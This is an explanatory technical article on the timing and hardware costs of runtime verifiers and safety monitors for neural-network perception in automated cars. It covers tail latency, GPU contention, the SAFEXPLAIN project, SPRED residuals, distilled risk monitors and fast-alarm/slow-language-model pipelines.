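A single check takes 0.68 s, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 9.4 m. Checking ten objects one after another takes 6.8 s, and the car travels 94 m. A camera that records ten images a second delivers 68 more images in that time, so the verifier would have to skip most of them.

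The frame period thus sets a second limit, on how much work the verifier can do. Meeting one limit does not guarantee meeting the other. If a check takes 300 ms per image, three processors can take turns and cover all ten images a second, but each verdict still arrives 300 ms after its image.

The car has more time if it has already detected the object. In the stopped-car scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, a tracker keeps a record of objects detected in earlier images. It drops the stopped car after the detector misses it in nine images in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten images a second, the crash comes 1.4 s after the misses begin. The misses do no harm for the first 0.9 s, because the tracker still has the car on record. A verifier could check only every fifth image and still examine at least two of the 14 missed images. But the tracker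 can't help with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car, because the detector has never reported that person.

A check's start time also matters. A verifier that needs only the camera image can work while the detector is still running, but one that examines the detector's boxes has to wait for them.

### Blocking, warning and recording

A blocking verifier checks each output before releasing it. This can prevent the car from braking for a false box, but it also delays correct boxes. At 50 km/h, every 100 ms of checking adds 1.4 m to the stopping distance for a real pedestrian. Engineers also have to decide whether to release a box if its check runs out of time. Releasing it is usually safer, because that risks a needless stop, while withholding it risks hiding a real obstacle.

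Blocking is therefore best for fast checks of false positives, such as measuring the gap under a bounding box. It is less useful when the network misses a pedestrian, because there is no box to hold back. In that case, the verifier should raise the alarm as soon as it can.

If the verifier reports later, the car can act on the detector's output without waiting for the check. Suppose the car brakes for the picture of a car on the billboard, and the verifier rejects the box after 680 ms. By then, the car has lost about 20 km/h under emergency braking at 8 m/s², or about 7 km/h under gentle braking at 3 m/s². A late rejection can cut the needless stop short, but it can't prevent the jolt, and a driver behind may already have had to brake.

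Explanations that only serve as a record have no such deadline. An investigator can wait for RT-VLA's commentary, a removal test or even a solver-based proof. The car only has to store the sensor data and log which version of the network was running.

### Slow runs matter more than average ones

A verifier that is fast on average can still finish too late on some runs. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024) reports timings for a safety filter on a Jetson AGX Orin. In one setting, the average run time was only about a third above the median, but the slowest run took about 87 times as long as the median.

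Engineers often set a limit on a high percentile of running time. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) proposes an acceptance test that requires stable outputs and a 99th-percentile running time of at most 100 ms. This is stricter than limiting the average, but it still allows one result in a hundred to be late, which could mean 360 late verdicts an hour at ten images a second. Late verdicts may also cluster, for example when a crowded crossing gives every program more work.

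Rare delays are hard to measure. Suppose one run in 5,000 coincides with a background task and takes 90 ms instead of 10 ms. At ten runs per second, this happens about every eight minutes, but a test of 1,000 runs has an 82% chance of missing it.

One way to limit the risk without observing the slowest run is Markov's inequality, which holds for any distribution of running times:

share of runs that take at least t ≤ average running time / t

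If the average is 10 ms, at most 10% of runs can take 100 ms or more. This bound is safe but very loose, since it allows one late verdict every second. Extreme value theory gives tighter estimates by fitting a curve to the slowest measured runs and extending it to rarer ones. According to *Probabilistic Timing Estimates in Scenarios Under Testing Constraints*, researchers have usually evaluated such methods with 1,000 to 100,000 measurements, but some projects cannot collect that many.

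The curve can also mislead if the very slowest runs have a separate cause, like the background task. Manau, Vilardell and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Low-Density Mixtures in High-Quantile Tails for pWCET Estimation*, propose a method that looks for such a group among the slowest runs and uses the result to choose which measurements to fit. They tested it on artificial data and measurements from an embedded computer.

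### Two models on one processor

A post-hoc verifier can delay the perception network's output even though it leaves the network's weights unchanged. Suppose the detector needs 60 ms per image on a graphics processor and the verifier needs 30 ms. If the processor runs one job at a time and the detector has just started on a new image, the verifier's result takes 90 ms instead of 30. If the verifier starts first, the detector finishes 30 ms late, which can delay emergency braking.

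The network and its verifier still compete for memory when they run at the same time. On the Jetson Orin Nano, the main processor, the graphics processor and the memory controller all share one memory bus. Lesage, Boniol and Pagetti (2024) describe the same problem on the older Jetson AGX Xavier, where running times vary much more when several programs run together than when one runs alone. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, add that manufacturers design such hardware for average speed rather than worst-case speed.

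Ordinary accuracy tests can't reveal whether a model runs too slowly. *When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough* (Swami, 2026) showed in an experiment on a Jetson Orin Nano that a model can miss its deadlines when other programs use the same hardware, even while its outputs stay stable and accurate. A team that tests the detector and verifier separately may therefore approve both and still deploy a system that is too slow.

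Engineers can limit the interference by controlling which operations each program sends to the graphics processor, as Lesage and colleagues do, or by dividing the processor between programs. *Peformance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) compares ways of dividing it. Hardware partitioning isolates programs well. A lighter method, available on Jetson Orin computers, reserves computing units for each program with little overhead, but the programs still share memory.

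Nesti and colleagues separate the programs more strictly by splitting one computer into two domains, with reserved memory bandwidth and separate parts of the cache. One domain runs the neural networks under Linux. The other runs a safety monitor and a simple backup controller, and takes over when the monitor flags the networks as unreliable. They demonstrated this on a pendulum and on a small rover with a camera and a LiDAR. The rover's monitor enforces simple limits, such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles.

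This arrangement suits a rule like the LiDAR verifier's height check. It suits a concept classifier less well, because Nesti and colleagues treat all neural networks as untrustworthy and keep them out of the protected domain. A neural-network verifier would run outside that domain, alongside the detector it checks, and the two would compete for the same processor.

The verifier can also run on a different processor from the perception network. NVIDIA's *Runtime Profile* describes a safety monitor that analyses three camera streams for a warehouse application with forklifts. The monitor and the perception system share one computer, but the monitor's image analysis runs on a vision processor instead of the graphics processor. The vision processor's two units were busy 46% and 24% of the time. The monitor also used less than 3% of one of the computer's 14 processor cores.

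Even here the separation is incomplete, because both programs decode the same video streams on one shared decoder, whose load averaged 4.5% but peaked at 35%. There is also limited room to add cameras. If the load rose in proportion to their number, six cameras would occupy the busier vision unit about 92% of the time. The published figures cover load and memory but not how long a verdict takes, and NVIDIA warns readers to treat them as indicative, "not as guaranteed limits".

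### SAFEXPLAIN

The European project SAFEXPLAIN (2022–2025) tried to solve the safety and timing problems together, with case studies on cars, trains and spacecraft. According to *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, the project developed three kinds of checks to run alongside a model. They test whether the input differs from the training data, whether the model can be trusted even on familiar inputs, and whether the input contains enough information, for instance when objects overlap. The partners also studied how to configure NVIDIA's Orin computer so that engineers could give real-time guarantees for programs running on it.

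SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) applies this design to a simulated car in CARLA. One component detects lanes and objects, another decides when to brake, and a third monitors perception quality. A fourth displays detections, warnings and system status, which gives a person some idea of why the car brakes.

In the space case study, a spacecraft approaches a satellite and estimates its position from camera images. *SAFEXPLAIN*, by AIKO, the company that led the study, describes a live demonstration on an Orin AGX in which the team added sensor noise, delayed the images and altered the model. The diagnostics detected every fault. The delayed images are the most relevant test here, because an old image can look normal and still lead to a wrong manoeuvre.

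Neither the CORDIS summary nor AIKO's account includes a running time or a false-alarm rate. They show that engineers can put monitoring and perception on one embedded computer, but not how quickly the monitor reacts when both are under full load. The project's timing research, including the two studies of rare slow runs, addresses how to obtain such figures.

### Checking fewer objects, or several at once

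The simplest way to save time is to skip the least important checks. If the LiDAR verifier's quick checks leave only two of ten boxes for shape fitting, the total time falls from 6.8 s to about 1.4 s.

Time and hardware limits mean that some objects get no full check. The verifier ignores cars more than 30 m ahead. A car covers that distance in 2.2 s at 50 km/h but in 0.8 s at 130 km/h, so a limit that suits a city street is too short for a motorway. A limit based on the time to reach an object would adapt to the car's speed, but an error in the estimated distance could exclude the very object that needs checking.

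Batching saves time without skipping any objects. A graphics processor can classify ten crops together instead of one after another. If one crop takes 3 ms and a batch of ten takes 8 ms, the verifier saves 22 ms. Keser and colleagues rely on batching for their concept classifier but have not published a running time. Batching doesn't change the verdicts or their justifications, but no result is ready until the whole batch is done. Engineers also need a maximum batch size to limit the worst-case time, and a rule for which objects come first when a crowded street contains more than the maximum.

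### A second opinion from the same pass

*Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities*, a SAFEXPLAIN publication, proposes checking a detector by running it two or three times with small changes to the input, such as added noise, and comparing what the outputs mean instead of requiring identical numbers. This can reveal both hardware faults and model errors, but it takes two or three times the computation of a single run.

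It also misses errors that the network repeats. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, studied models that receive a description of an object and write the coordinates of a box around it. They queried four of the models seven more times, with changes such as shifted images and added noise. Depending on the model, 21% to 48% of the wrong boxes stayed in roughly the same place every time.

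Their detector, SPRED, needs no second query. Before the model writes its box, a simple linear map reads another box from the model's activations. SPRED then calculates the "self-prediction residual":

residual = 1 − IoU(box read from the activations, written box)

The residual is 0 when the boxes coincide and 1 when they don't overlap. Cui and colleagues trained the map on the model's own answers, so it needs no hand-drawn boxes. SPRED combines the residual with a probe that predicts how much the model's answer would change if someone asked again. The probe also needs no hand-drawn boxes, but training it takes two extra queries per example.

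On three models, answering with SPRED took 0.997 to 1.126 times as long as answering without it, whereas asking the model seven more times takes eight passes in total. The box SPRED reads from the activations is much less accurate than the one the model writes, with an IoU of at least 0.5 in 39% to 47% of cases, compared with 85% to 88% for the written box. It is still useful because a large disagreement between the two boxes often means that the written one is around the wrong object.

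Cui and colleagues tested what happens if a person reviews the 20% of answers with the highest error scores. The review would catch 60.7% of the boxes on a wrong object with the residual, compared with 50.5% without it. For errors of all kinds, the share rose only from 51.8% to 52.4%, so the residual mostly changes which errors the review finds. This is worthwhile if braking for the wrong object is worse than drawing a loose box around the right one.

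SPRED saves time but loses independence, because both boxes come from the same activations. It is also unclear how much the residual depends on the particular model. When Cui and colleagues replaced it with the average residual of five other models, the average worked about as well, so a high residual may mainly mean that the request is difficult. When one model was right and another chose the wrong object, the residual identified the wrong model in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

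SPRED raises an alarm because the two boxes disagree, but that disagreement doesn't explain why the model chose the wrong object. The method also needs objects that are wide compared with the map's error, which is about a tenth of the image's width or height. A pedestrian forty metres away is much narrower than that. Cui and colleagues found little benefit on a dataset with many small objects, and they did not test driving scenes.

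Other monitors save time in the same way. Keser and Knoll's LFA reads a detector's activations and takes less than a millisecond, but it can't show which object is missing. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that avoids a separate classifier for every concept. It converts the camera image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image's content, and measures how far that embedding is from those of reference images.

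In one example, a rule requires that a robot has not grasped an object. Four successive images have distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427 from reference images of an ungrasped object. The limit is 0.409, so the monitor raises an alarm at the fourth image. Engineers can add a concept by supplying new reference images, without training another network. However, two images can be similar for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as having the same background.

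### Predicting an explanation instead of computing it

Explaining the perception network itself is often slow because the network must be run many times. Shapley values, for example, measure how much each part of an image contributes to an output, averaged over the possible orders in which the parts could be revealed. Ten parts give 1,024 combinations of visible and hidden parts, and 50 give more than a quadrillion, so practical methods test only a sample of the combinations. At 20 ms a run, even 500 combinations take 10 s.

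In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2022) train a second network to predict in one pass how much each part of an image contributes to the original network's output. During training, they hide random parts of the image and run the original network on what remains. They penalise the second network if its predicted contributions for the visible parts don't add up to the change in the original network's output. The time-consuming runs happen before deployment, and the original network stays unchanged.

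Unlike Keser's concept classifier, such a network is trained to describe what influenced the model it explains. But it only predicts the result of a test, without running that test on the current image. The prediction may be wrong for an unusual scene, which is when an explanation matters most. Engineers can recompute a sample of the explanations afterwards to estimate how often this happens. The output also shows only which parts of the image mattered, so it doesn't distinguish a wheel from the shadow beside it if both lie in the same part.

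### Distilling a language model's judgement

A vision-language model can recognise situations that are hard to describe with rules, but it is usually too slow to check every image. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model only to train a smaller monitor. The monitor warns when a car risks breaking rules such as stopping for a school bus, letting an emergency vehicle pass or following a temporary lane through roadworks.

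The vision-language model labels every tenth image of a simulated drive as safe or risky, and the next nine images get the same label. A second network, a world model, condenses four camera views into a short list of numbers and learns to predict how that list will change. A small classifier then learns to recognise risk from these numbers. In operation, the monitor can also apply the classifier to the world model's predictions for the next 50 time steps (five seconds).

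The monitor took a median of 9.44 ms per image, compared with 2,917 ms for the vision-language model. In the stopped-car scenario, the vision-language model's verdict would arrive about a second and a half after the crash. However, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of distillation because the model's time includes sending images to a cloud service. Cheng and colleagues also ran the monitor on a workstation with a powerful graphics processor, not on a car's computer.

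Average accuracy fell from 94.1% to 89.5% in the situations the monitor had trained on most. The table shows where the errors occurred, in per cent. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Situation | Risky images caught by language model | Risky images caught by LSRE | Safe images flagged by language model | Safe images flagged by LSRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
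| Emergency vehicle | 84 | 99 | 2 | 25 |
| Roadworks | 90 | 92 | 0 | 15 |
| School bus | 97 | 93 | 2 | 6 |

The small monitor thus catches about as many risky images but raises far more false alarms in these scenes. Some of these false alarms are probably early warnings. Cheng and colleagues report that the monitor warned an average of 2.5 s before the labelled start of a dangerous event, and images from before that point presumably count as safe.

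The monitor at first flagged 8.29% of the images from half an hour of normal driving. Cheng and colleagues reduced this to 0.98% by using two thresholds and keeping the monitor's previous result when the score lies between them. That is still about 350 flagged images an hour, although many may belong to the same alarm.

Distillation also removes the explanation for a verdict. A vision-language model can identify the school bus that caused its verdict, though its explanation isn't always faithful, while LSRE outputs only a risk score. LSRE's errors are also not independent of the vision-language model's, because LSRE is trained on that model's labels, including the wrong ones.

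### A fast alarm and a slow explanation

A car can still use a language model if a faster system gives it enough time to run. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) describes such a system. A fast detector compares an embedding of the current scene with embeddings from normal operation. If the scene is unusual, a slower language model determines whether it is dangerous and which fallback to use. Meanwhile, the planner only chooses movements that keep the possible fallbacks available until the language model finishes.

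A car at 50 km/h travels about 40 m while waiting 2.9 s for an answer. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² during the wait, it covers about 32 m and slows to about 29 km/h. This makes the ride somewhat slower and less comfortable, but the car can then stop in a much shorter distance. Slowing down for every unusual scene would be more dangerous on a motorway with traffic close behind.

The slow language model examines only the scenes that the fast detector flags. If a billboard photograph or a missed pedestrian doesn't make the scene look unusual to the detector, the language model never examines it. The detector bases its alarm on a distance between embeddings, so the language model's later explanation isn't the reason for that alarm. An investigator would need records from both to understand why the car slowed down and why it then stopped or drove on.

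Alarms also have to be rare enough for the slow model to keep up. In DriveAlignBench, which compares a driving model's text with its path, the fastest lane-aware judge took 0.10 s per plan and flagged about 45 of 100 plans, while the more precise DeepSeek judge took 3.75 s per plan. If a car produced ten plans a second and sent every flagged plan to DeepSeek, about 17 copies of DeepSeek would have to run at the same time. If the fast judge flagged only one plan in a hundred, one copy would usually be enough.
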